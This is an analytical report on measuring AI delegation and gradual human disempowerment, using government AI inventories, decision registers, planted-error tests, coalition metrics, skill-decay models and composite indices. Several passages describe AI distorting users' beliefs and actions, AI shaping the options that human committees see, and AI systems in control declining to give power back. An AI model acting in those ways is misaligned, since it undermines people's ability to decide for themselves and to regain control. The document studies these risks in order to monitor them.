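Governments mostly count systems. US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, but the growth rate since 2024 is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The two totals probably differ because some agencies filed late. Only 1,818 of the 2025 uses were in operation or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

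Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 because it began to list research projects, without any major change in what it did. That accounts for more than a quarter of the increase measured from Brookings' baseline. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, lets agencies certify common commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. More than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, but this may add nothing to the headline count.

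The high-impact category is the part of the inventory closest to decisions, and its definition changed too. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In 2025 they had to flag those whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The number flagged rose from 351 to 445, but the flagged share fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched over 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. More than half of the explanations for the downgrades relied on the new wording.

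Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled them out. Including them would raise the share to 15.4% (555 of 3,611). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to judge whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Under the newer test, the loan office in its third year could declare its software low-impact because an officer still clicks to confirm.

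The United Kingdom's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has a broader test. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the preceding year. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later found 136, from 73 public bodies. The increase mainly reflects departments catching up with a duty to publish. Some tools will stay off the register because the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions for reasons such as law enforcement and commercial interests.

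A complete inventory would still reveal little about delegation, because it would not show how many decisions each system makes or how binding its output is. The 367 platforms in the European database would take up the same few hundred lines whether they made 245 decisions a second or 245 a year. *When is a decision automated?* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials still decided every case, but the software determined how closely they examined it.

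### How far automation went in trading

In securities trading, people stopped approving many individual decisions long ago. In January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically attributed half or more of US share volume to high-frequency trading, in which software places and cancels orders within fractions of a second. Nobody could review such orders one by one, so people kept control by setting limits in advance and keeping the power to halt or undo trades.

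On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and the exchanges then used their powers to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. American brokers must now check orders against preset financial limits before sending them to an exchange. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

These controls can fail. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its staff had full authority to stop the software but could not find the fault in time. The automated share of Knight's orders would have been much the same the day before, so no one could have foreseen the failure from it.

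Trading regulators collect a more useful record. Under EU rules that took effect in January 2018, an investment firm had to report which person or algorithm executed each transaction and, where the firm chose the investment itself, which person or algorithm chose it. This resembles the split between planning and execution that Anthropic's classifier is meant to detect in coding sessions, but firms were legally required to report it. Where a person and an algorithm shared the execution, the firm named whichever was primarily responsible, which creates the same difficulty as "principal basis".

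### What a decision register would need

A register of delegation would first list every decision of a given kind, including those made without AI and those that changed nothing, so that AI's share could be calculated. For each decision, it would record whether the AI advised, decided unless someone overruled it, or decided alone. It would also record whether a person changed the AI's answer, and what was at stake, such as the money involved, whether the answer was a refusal, and how easily someone could reverse it.

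The AI's role is the hardest of these to record honestly. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) holds in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that human participation must be active and not merely symbolic. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, ruling that a German credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A register could likewise count an AI's advice as a decision if officials almost never reject it.

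American mortgage records come close to this design. Under rules that took effect in 2018, larger lenders had to report each application, approved or not, with the loan amount, any automated underwriting system they used, the system's recommendation and their own decision. Regulators could therefore calculate how often lenders departed from the software's recommendations, but outsiders could not, because the public file omits those recommendations to protect applicants' privacy.

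*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) compares the European moderation database with ten questions that a decision record should answer. The database's format covers four in full and two in part. The gaps include how to challenge the decision and whether a reader could reconstruct it from the record. In 18 of 25 real statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Brandes also shows that a false record can have every field filled in and pass every automatic check, so auditors would have to observe a sample of real cases.

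### A thousand benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims in a month and uses software on all of them. The software decides small claims on its own. For medium claims, its decision takes effect after five days unless an officer objects. For large claims, it makes a recommendation and an officer decides.

| AI's role | Claims | Officer changed the answer | Overrule rate | Average value | Total value |
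|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | 600 | – | – | £200 | £120,000 |
| Decides unless overruled | 300 | 6 | 2% | £1,000 | £300,000 |
| Advises | 100 | 25 | 25% | £8,000 | £800,000 |

An inventory would list one system. The office could truthfully report several different levels of automation:

Software decides alone, by claims: 600/1,000 = 60%

Software decides alone, by value: £120,000/£1,220,000 ≈ 10%

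Software's answer stands: (600 + 294 + 75)/1,000 = 96.9%

Now suppose that the office lets the software settle 200 of the medium claims alone. The fully automated share rises from 60% to 80%, but officers would have changed only about four of those answers (2% of 200), worth about £4,000. If the office instead automated the 100 large claims, the share would rise by 10 points, but 25 people would get a different answer, on claims worth about £200,000. An index of delegation should therefore give more weight to the second change. Neither figure covers who may rewrite the office's rules. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measures come closer to addressing that.

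The 2% overrule rate on the medium claims is as ambiguous as a low rate of interrupting an agent. The office could test whether officers still check the answers by giving them 25 of these claims each month without showing them the software's decision. If officers disagreed with the software on 10% of these claims over a year, but overruled it on only 2% when they saw its answer first, seeing the answer would be preventing about four in five objections. With a year's sample of 300 claims, the 10% would have a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. Some of the objections would be mistaken, so a senior officer would need to review the disputed claims. The exercise would also test whether officers could still decide claims unaided.

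## Measures of human influence itself

Usage logs, payment records and decision registers count what people hand over to AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such figures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important, and many people would welcome the change. A benefits office's register would show the same 600 small claims settled by software whether the office had freed its officers to investigate large claims or was about to lay them off.

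The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given sector to help interpret that sector's adoption figures. It also lists more direct signs of lost influence: people have less power by some formal measure, they can't predict what a system will do, they report being disempowered, or they approve an AI's decisions without really reviewing them.

### Power, prediction and self-report

Research on AI agents formally defines power as how well someone could achieve a goal from their present position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a loan office's director might want any of four lending policies. By this measure, she has full power if she can put all four into effect, and half if the software's supplier supports only two. The result doesn't depend on how many applications the software decides, so the post's objection doesn't apply to it.

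It has a different weakness, which the post illustrates with an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The formal measure assumes that people always make the best available choice. If the director has four unlabelled settings, one for each policy, the measure still gives her full power:

Director who knows the settings: gets the policy she wants 4 times in 4 = 100%

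Director who has to guess: 1 time in 4 = 25%

The index in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* can also separate the two kinds of use, because it turns negative when an AI adviser leaves someone better off than they would have been alone. Someone who could attain 60 alone scores −15 if they attain 75 with the adviser, and +15 if they attain 45. But gains from good advice can offset a decline in what the person could still attain without it. The index also measures everything against the person's original goals, and the paper leaves the possibility that the adviser changes those goals to future work. Once everyone had an adviser, nobody could observe what a person would attain alone.

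Prediction is easier to test. The post's example is an artist, who has more control when realising a particular vision than when prompting an AI and choosing among the results. The loan office could ask its officers to predict the software's answers to 100 applications. If the software approves 80 of them, an officer who always says "approve" will be right 80 times, so only the improvement on 80 counts:

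Officer who predicts 90 correctly: (90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 50% of the possible improvement

That score could keep the same meaning for decades. However, people can predict systems that they have no influence over. For example, an applicant may correctly expect a refusal but be unable to change it. A low score is therefore better evidence of lost influence than a high score is of retained influence.

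Self-report is the cheapest of the post's suggestions and probably the least reliable. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, judgments or actions. Ratings were lower than usual when users had visibly acted on the AI's words or judgments and later regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. A survey would miss these users because they don't know anything is wrong.

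### Planted errors

To detect approval without real review, the post proposes sending reviewers examples that they ought to flag and checking whether they do. Unlike with an overrule rate, the tester knows how many answers were wrong, so reviewers who miss most of the planted errors are not reviewing properly, however good the software is. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes people trusting AI decisions that plainly contradict common sense, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call human review far from perfect at finding mistakes.

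The loan office might mix 200 fictitious applications, each with a wrong recommendation, into the real ones each year. If officers caught 120, the detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about seven points. A fall to 50% the next year would be just large enough to distinguish from chance variation.

The errors would also have to be equally hard to detect every year. A misplaced decimal point in someone's income is much easier to spot than a well-forged payslip. Manheim and Homewood stress that oversight requires people to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design, and how it responds to change. A reviewer who lacks the understanding needed to catch one type of error may miss every case of it, so the office should publish a separate detection rate for each type.

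A commenter on the post calls the test a good idea but expects it to focus on failures that are predictable and easy to construct. They add that institutional incentives can make oversight fail even when reviewers do their job. A firm may act too slowly on a warning, or may not want to act because doing so could expose it to liability. Manheim and Homewood describe a related problem, in which a firm includes a human reviewer to satisfy a formal requirement but doesn't build the system to respect the reviewer's judgment.

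The office could address part of this by following each planted error until somebody corrects the decision:

Officers flag the error: 120/200 = 60%

Managers pass it on: 80/200 = 40%

The office corrects the decision within a month: 50/200 = 25%

The 60% figure describes the reviewers and the 25% figure the institution. The test works only if managers don't know which applications are fictitious. Even then, it can't reproduce a case in which admitting the error would cost the firm millions.

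### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux measure how much say people have in group decisions, whereas planted errors test whether people can correct single decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members whose agreement settles the outcome whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power when any one member left.

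They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition has, and who those members are. For example, if a lending committee has five seats and decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten ways to choose three members from five:

(5 × 4 × 3) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10

The table shows what happens to those ten coalitions as AI systems replace people on the committee.

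| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Human share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

As AI systems take more seats, the human share falls steadily, but people's ability to decide without AI support falls unevenly. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, people can still decide without AI support, but only if all three of them agree. With three AI seats, people can no longer do so, and the AI systems can decide alone. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would therefore allow two AI seats but not three. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider such minimum requirements for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure.

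They identify three pathways by which people lose influence. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group, as in the table. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee shrank from five people to three and then to one, the size of a minimal coalition would fall from three to two to one, and the number of such coalitions from ten to three to one. In agenda control, AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide.

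The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A series that counts minimal coalitions therefore has a fixed endpoint of one, but reaching it doesn't by itself show that humans have lost influence. A jury that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, consisting of all its members, and a human dictator is a minimal coalition of one. Interpreting the count also requires knowing the coalition's size and membership.

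### Influence without a vote

Agenda control is the hardest test for these metrics because it can leave every formal vote with a person. For example, the lending committee's five human members might choose among three policies that software selected from 40. All ten minimal coalitions consist entirely of people, even though the committee never saw the other 37 policies. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as practically invisible because people don't know about the options that the AI left out.

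The model can represent this influence if the analyst knows about it. To adopt any given policy, the committee needs the software to shortlist it and three members to vote for it:

Counting votes only: 10 minimal coalitions of 3 people, all of them human

Counting the shortlist too: 10 minimal coalitions of 3 people and the software, none of them all-human

Suppose a committee chooses policies from a shortlist drawn up by software. If only the final vote is counted, the committee's decisions are under complete human control. If the shortlisting is counted too, none of them is possible without AI. The metrics are therefore only as good as the record of who can block or shape a choice, and compiling that record takes an investigation. One way to check how much a shortlist matters would be to occasionally put a rejected option back in, unlabelled. If the committee chose these options about as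 often as the others, the software would be excluding policies that people might well have wanted.

Advice raises the same problem. If three of the five members always vote as one AI system recommends, that system in effect holds three seats, though the formal count shows none. Detecting this would require members to cast votes before seeing the advice. Boudreaux does something similar, laying out ideas before asking a model anything, out of concern about accepting whatever it offers.

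Counting formal seats can also exaggerate AI influence. Three AI committee members from different suppliers might rarely agree, so their ability to outvote people would seldom matter. If shareholders could remove all three at the next meeting, the coalition that appoints the committee would be more important than the AI majority on it. A series should therefore cover decisions about who gets a vote as well as ordinary votes.

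Boudreaux suggests tracking over time how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide an AI's authority is. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. These measures would help with committees, courts and ministries. It is much less clear how to list the decisive coalitions in a market or a culture, where millions of people affect the outcome but none has a formal role in deciding it.

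### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Much of AI's influence on people comes through private advice. *Who's in Charge?* looks for harmful cases of this influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

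For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might wrongly come to believe that the land is degraded scrub. They might know the facts but give way to pressure to care less about the forest than they otherwise would. Or they might care about the forest but let an AI write a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have had these effects. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while leaving many decisions in different parts of life to the AI counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

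| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates vary much more by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall just because people wrote more code with Claude, even if its influence on relationships stayed the same.

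The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret over a message that the AI had drafted. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Those are about 2% and 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential of the same kind:

Actions: 0.018% / (1/113 + 1/6,000) ≈ 2%

Beliefs: 0.048% / (1/245 + 1/1,300) ≈ 10%

Both are probably underestimates, because many people never notice the problem or don't return to the conversation to mention it. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, which would be particularly hard to recognise from a transcript.

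The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe ones, which are rare. The ranking of topics is probably sound, but the exact rates are less reliable.

To measure change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the topics where it was most common, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The same classifier classified the conversations from every month, which avoids the series breaks that affect Anthropic's automation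 share.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it took place over several months, and *Who's in Charge?* doesn't attribute it to them. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. As models improve, users may also send fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 rated conversations, 600 might be about simple failures and 30 might have disempowerment potential. If the failures fell to 100 and nothing else changed:

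Before: 30/1,000 = 3%

After: 30/500 = 6%

The rate would double with no change in the number of worrying conversations. Drawing a random sample of all conversations every year and rating it by the same method would avoid this problem. The researchers have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could produce comparable figures.

Such a series would still cover only part of gradual disempowerment. The study examines conversations one at a time and can't follow a person from one to the next. It also covers individuals, not institutions, so it would miss an applicant whom the loan office's software refuses. And its definition deliberately leaves out lost abilities that people don't need to live by their values, such as navigating by the stars when they have GPS. That is reasonable for an individual, but a society could lose skills it would need to change course.

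### Models of skill and delegation

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the influence people have now from the chance that they lose it permanently. People could have little influence over a system for a time and still be able to regain it, so a measure of present influence doesn't show how much dependence has built up. A few mathematical models describe how dependence might build up.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, track a worker's skill, s, and the share of tasks the worker delegates, d. Both run from 0 to 1. In their main model:

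rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f × d × s]

rate of change of d = k × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill, f is how strongly skills fade without practice, and k is how quickly people adjust their delegation. People gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by delegating them. They delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. This feedback produces two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. Small initial differences can determine which outcome a person reaches.

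In one of their examples, the worker starts with a skill of 0.4, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and the worker delegates 30% of tasks. The expected error on a task is (1 − skill)², so AI helps at first:

Without AI: (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36

With AI: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.33

With f = 2 and k = 3, the worker then moves towards full delegation, where the error is 0.25. Without AI, practice would eventually have brought the error close to zero. The worker's skill rises at first, from 0.40 to about 0.44, before it declines. A skill test in the early years would therefore be reassuring even as the worker was becoming dependent on the AI. If the worker kept delegation at 30% permanently, skill would settle at about 0.54. In this model, skill collapses in the long run because people delegate more as the AI outperforms them, not because of AI use as such.

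In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely and makes delegation look beneficial for longer. They say the model describes qualitative behaviour and isn't calibrated to real people. The practical lesson is that an indicator should measure unaided skill as well as output, and should keep measuring both after any initial gain.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to quantify a similar model. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability while AI capability is below 0.80 on a scale where 1 is expert human level. They keep 59% at 0.85 and only 16% at 0.90. When people must do 20% of tasks without AI, they keep 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation.

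The evidence Park and colleagues draw on is more useful than the threshold. They cite a study in which 19 experienced endoscopists detected 21% fewer precancerous growths without AI after 12 weeks of working with it. In another, students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in exams taken without it, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no drop. But they fit the forgetting rate to a single observation in each of these fields, so the fit can't test the model. They also compare the model with 15 countries' school mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as the measure of delegation, but those scores could have changed for many other reasons.

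Their method also puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold, so the threshold isn't much use as a warning level in a long-run series. The tests behind it also provide little evidence about whole jobs.

The claim that dependence is nearly irreversible needs care too. Their equation for human capability, H, is

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is delegation, α is the learning rate, β is the forgetting rate, and ε = 0.01 lets people relearn from nothing. They put the recovery time at around 1/(αε), or 100/α. If the AI disappears completely, so that D = 0, solving the equation gives a much shorter time:

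From no capability to half: about 4.6/α

From a quarter to half: about 1.1/α

Starting from nothing takes about four times as long as starting from a quarter, but it does not make dependence permanent. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI remains available and they keep using it. Whether a real institution could stop using it is a separate question.

The speed of the loss is just as uncertain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, which would halve it in a little over eight years. It cites, among other evidence, a finding that people lost 10–15% of a skill per month when they relied on AI. Even at 10% a month, they would lose about 72% of the skill in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). Forecasts of when dependence becomes irreversible can therefore differ by a factor of ten or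 more, depending on which evidence the modeller uses.

Shared knowledge can also decline. MIT describes a model in which accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn for themselves, even though their learning maintains the general knowledge everyone uses. In this model, AI can leave society better off if it is moderately accurate but worse off if it is very accurate. Testing each worker separately would miss part of this loss, because a worker may depend on colleagues, teachers and textbooks that are also disappearing.

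### Restoration drills

Boudreaux gives three reasons why an organisation might be unable to restore human decision-making: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many connected systems might be too costly and complex. The restoration test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, run as a drill without the AI, would directly test people's skills and some of the practical obstacles. It would reveal little about whether a powerful AI would give up control in a real dispute.

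The loan office receives about 250 applications in a normal week. Once a year, its staff could take a week's worth of copied applications and decide them without AI, while the software continues to serve the real applicants. The results over ten years might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications the software decides in a normal week | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Time until staff decide their first application | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days |
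| Applications staff decide during the drill | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Sound decisions among those | 190 | 102 | 28 |
| Sound decisions as a share of 250 | 76% | 41% | 11% |

The software decides 90% of applications throughout, so a record of automated decisions would show no change, but the drill shows that the office has lost most of its ability to take the work back.

The office should also record how many officers took part. If there were ten in the first year and two in the tenth, each decided 20 applications in both years:

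Year 1: 200/10 = 20

Year 10: 40/2 = 20

The lower volume would then come entirely from lost posts, which the office could refill if trained people were available. The fall in the share of sound decisions, from 95% (190 of 200) to 70% (28 of 40), would suggest a loss of skill, which takes longer to repair.

Judging which decisions were sound becomes harder as experienced officers retire. The office could include old applications for which it knows whether the borrower repaid. But it knows this only for people who received a loan, so it would also need refused applications that a panel of experienced officers had judged in the first year. Reusing some of these cases in every drill would help keep the standard constant, as long as staff never saw the answers.

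A drill also gives staff practice, so an office that runs one every year may become less dependent on AI than its rivals. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures raise human capability 2.7-fold. To measure lending as a whole, a regulator could therefore choose different offices at random each year. It would have to make participation compulsory, because the offices least able to work without AI would be the least likely to volunteer.

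The regulator should also bar the offices from borrowing staff during the week. One lender can hire experienced officers from another, but that wouldn't help if every lender needed them at once.

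## Combining several series into one reading

A restoration drill tests one office and a decision register covers one kind of decision, but gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies, so tracking it requires putting many partial records together. The AI Delegation Curve, a small independent project, converts every record to a common scale and averages the results. Economists at Stanford University instead keep their series separate and grade each one by a published rule.

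### An index modelled on the carbon dioxide record

Svelte Themes' *Delegation Curve*, apparently an older description of the project, likens its tracking of AI's influence on decisions to the Keeling Curve, the graph of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa. The project covers nine domains: content moderation, algorithmic trading, software development, customer support, credit decisions, medical diagnosis, legal work, recruitment and education. thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* puts the combined score at 45.8 out of 100 for the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025.

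The compilers produce the score in four steps.

1. They collect three or four indicators for each domain from transparency reports, regulatory filings, surveys and research. Software fetches some of the values, and people enter others by hand with a citation.
2. They convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100. Percentages stay as they are, while counts need a baseline and a ceiling.
3. They take a weighted average of the indicators in each domain.
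4. They take a weighted average of the nine domain scores.

For a count, the conversion is

score = 100 × (value − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The medical domain, for example, uses the number of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Suppose there are 1,500 of them and the baseline is zero. A ceiling of 3,000 gives a score of 50, and a ceiling of 5,000 gives 30. The compilers have to pick a ceiling because nobody knows how many devices there could eventually be. Once the count passes that ceiling, further devices add nothing to the index.

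The project warns that its score does not mean AI makes 45.8% of human decisions. The older description presented it as "what percentage of consequential decisions are made by AI", and the one-line summary beside the project's code still uses similar words. The warning is right, because the index mixes different kinds of percentage. For example, an index could take either of two figures from the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the 75% of firms that used AI or the 2% of AI uses that were fully autonomous.

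The index also has status bands, which make the score easy to misread. Scores below 40 are "Nominal", those from 40 to 74.9 are "Elevated", and those of 75 or more are "Autonomous". The 2025 score was 37.7 on the current method, so the index has moved from "Nominal" to "Elevated". If adoption rates in the nine domains approached 100%, they could push the score towards "Autonomous" while people still made most of the decisions. The index would also run out of room soon. If 8.1 points is about a year's growth, it would reach 100 in less than seven years at that pace:

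(100 − 45.8) / 8.1 ≈ 6.7 years

### What the weights decide

Suppose that an index has only two domains, content moderation at 80 and medical diagnosis at 20.

Equal weights: (80 + 20) / 2 = 50

Three to one in favour of moderation: (3 × 80 + 20) / 4 = 65

Three to one in favour of diagnosis: (80 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 35

A score of 35 falls in the Delegation Curve's "Nominal" band and the other two scores fall in "Elevated", so the choice of weights alone can change the status. A score of 50 could also come from two domains at 50 each, which would be a very different society from one in which software removes most posts and doctors still make most diagnoses.

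NOAA's greenhouse gas index also combines different things: carbon dioxide, methane and several other gases. But NOAA doesn't have to choose weights, because it measures each gas by the heating it causes, in watts per square metre. Delegation has no such common unit. Weighting by the number of decisions would make content moderation dominate the index, and weighting by money would favour trading. Weighting by the harm a wrong decision can do would favour medicine, but someone would have to judge how the harm of a wrongly deleted post compares with that of a missed tumour.

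The choice of domains is a weighting as well, with a weight of zero for whatever the compilers leave out. The nine domains are mostly ones where people already use a lot of AI, and they don't include childcare, building work, courts or parliaments. Suppose that all domains count equally and the compilers add a tenth with a score of 10:

(9 × 45.8 + 10) / 10 ≈ 42.2

The index would drop by 3.6 points, nearly half of its rise since 2025, although nothing in the world had changed.

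### Restating the past

Adding a domain would break the series unless the compilers also recalculated the earlier scores. When the Delegation Curve's sources or scoring rules improve, thinkwright can recalculate past scores to match, and it keeps the older published runs in the dataset. The 8.1-point rise is therefore the difference between two scores calculated by the same method.

Official statisticians also restate their figures. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a US government agency, estimated that workers had received 52.9% of output in the second quarter. In September it lowered the estimate to 52.8%, and both releases are still publicly available.

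Restating works well when compilers still have the original measurements, as NOAA did. It is riskier when a new indicator has no earlier data. Suppose a domain relies on one survey, which gives 30 in 2025 and 40 in 2026. In 2026 the compilers add a second indicator, which is at 70 and did not exist the year before. With equal weights, the domain scores 55 in 2026, but its growth since 2025 depends on what the compilers assume for the second indicator's missing 2025 value.

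| Treatment of the new indicator | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of both years | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Added in 2026 only | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Added to both, with an assumed 50 in 2025 | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Added to both, with an assumed 65 in 2025 | 47.5 | 55 | 7.5 |

All four rises come from the same evidence. Compilers who revise past figures after seeing the results may also unintentionally choose the version that shows the trend they expected. Archived runs let outsiders catch this. Publishing one quarter's scores under both the old and new methods would make it even easier, because readers could see how much of a change came from the method.

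The Delegation Curve's data, weights and code are public, so a sceptic can rerun it with different weights, which nobody can do with Ramp's or Microsoft's figures. But rerunning it can't fix weak inputs, and the project says its figures for recruitment, medicine, law and education still rely heavily on surveys and indirect measures. Even in content moderation, which the project considers one of its stronger domains, the figure depends on how each platform interprets "fully automated".

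### Stanford's twelve indicators

Reporting the series separately avoids having to choose weights for them. The *Tracking AI Influence* dashboard presents indicators of AI's role in society alongside recent news. It covers companionship and creativity as well as work and government, so its scope is closer than the Delegation Curve's to that of gradual disempowerment. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a more conventional panel in July, with a data file that other researchers can extend, and found limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment. Panels like these leave readers to judge whether a given rise is large.

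The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) makes that judgment by a fixed rule. Its AI Economic Indicators, launched in June 2026, include a tracker of 12 series for the US economy, first called the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed the Transformation Tracker. The tracker is meant to detect explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines replace workers so well that output no longer depends on the supply of labour. Such growth would remove the dependence on human work that, in Kulveit and colleagues' account, gives people much of their influence, though it is not the same as disempowerment.

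The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) starts from six tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab kept three: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology in capital. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because transformation could raise or lower it, and productivity gains outside the national accounts because regular estimates are hard to find. It also dropped the ease with which capital can replace labour, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. This last omission is unfortunate for anyone interested in disempowerment, because that test bears most directly on whether institutions still need people.

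The lab then added other series and graded each of the 12.

| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
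| Contradictory evidence | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that additional labour and capital don't explain. The grading rule works as follows.

1. The lab converts each share, p, to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight trend to each series, typically from 1997 to 2019, and allows for the tendency of one unusually high reading to follow another.
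3. It simulates many artificial histories from that fit and fits a new trend to each, so that the results reflect uncertainty about the trend itself.
4. From each new fit it simulates the years after 2019, centring them on the trend's value in 2010.
5. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated range. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild, and one at the 95th or above is strong. Anything else is neutral.

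The logit partly addresses saturation. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to it, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, so the same increase counts for more near the ceiling. Compilers of adoption rates could use the same conversion.

The cut-offs also show how many high grades to expect by chance. If all 12 series only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, the rule would still assign each grade to some of them. The May result comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

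| | Contradictory | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| May 2026 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
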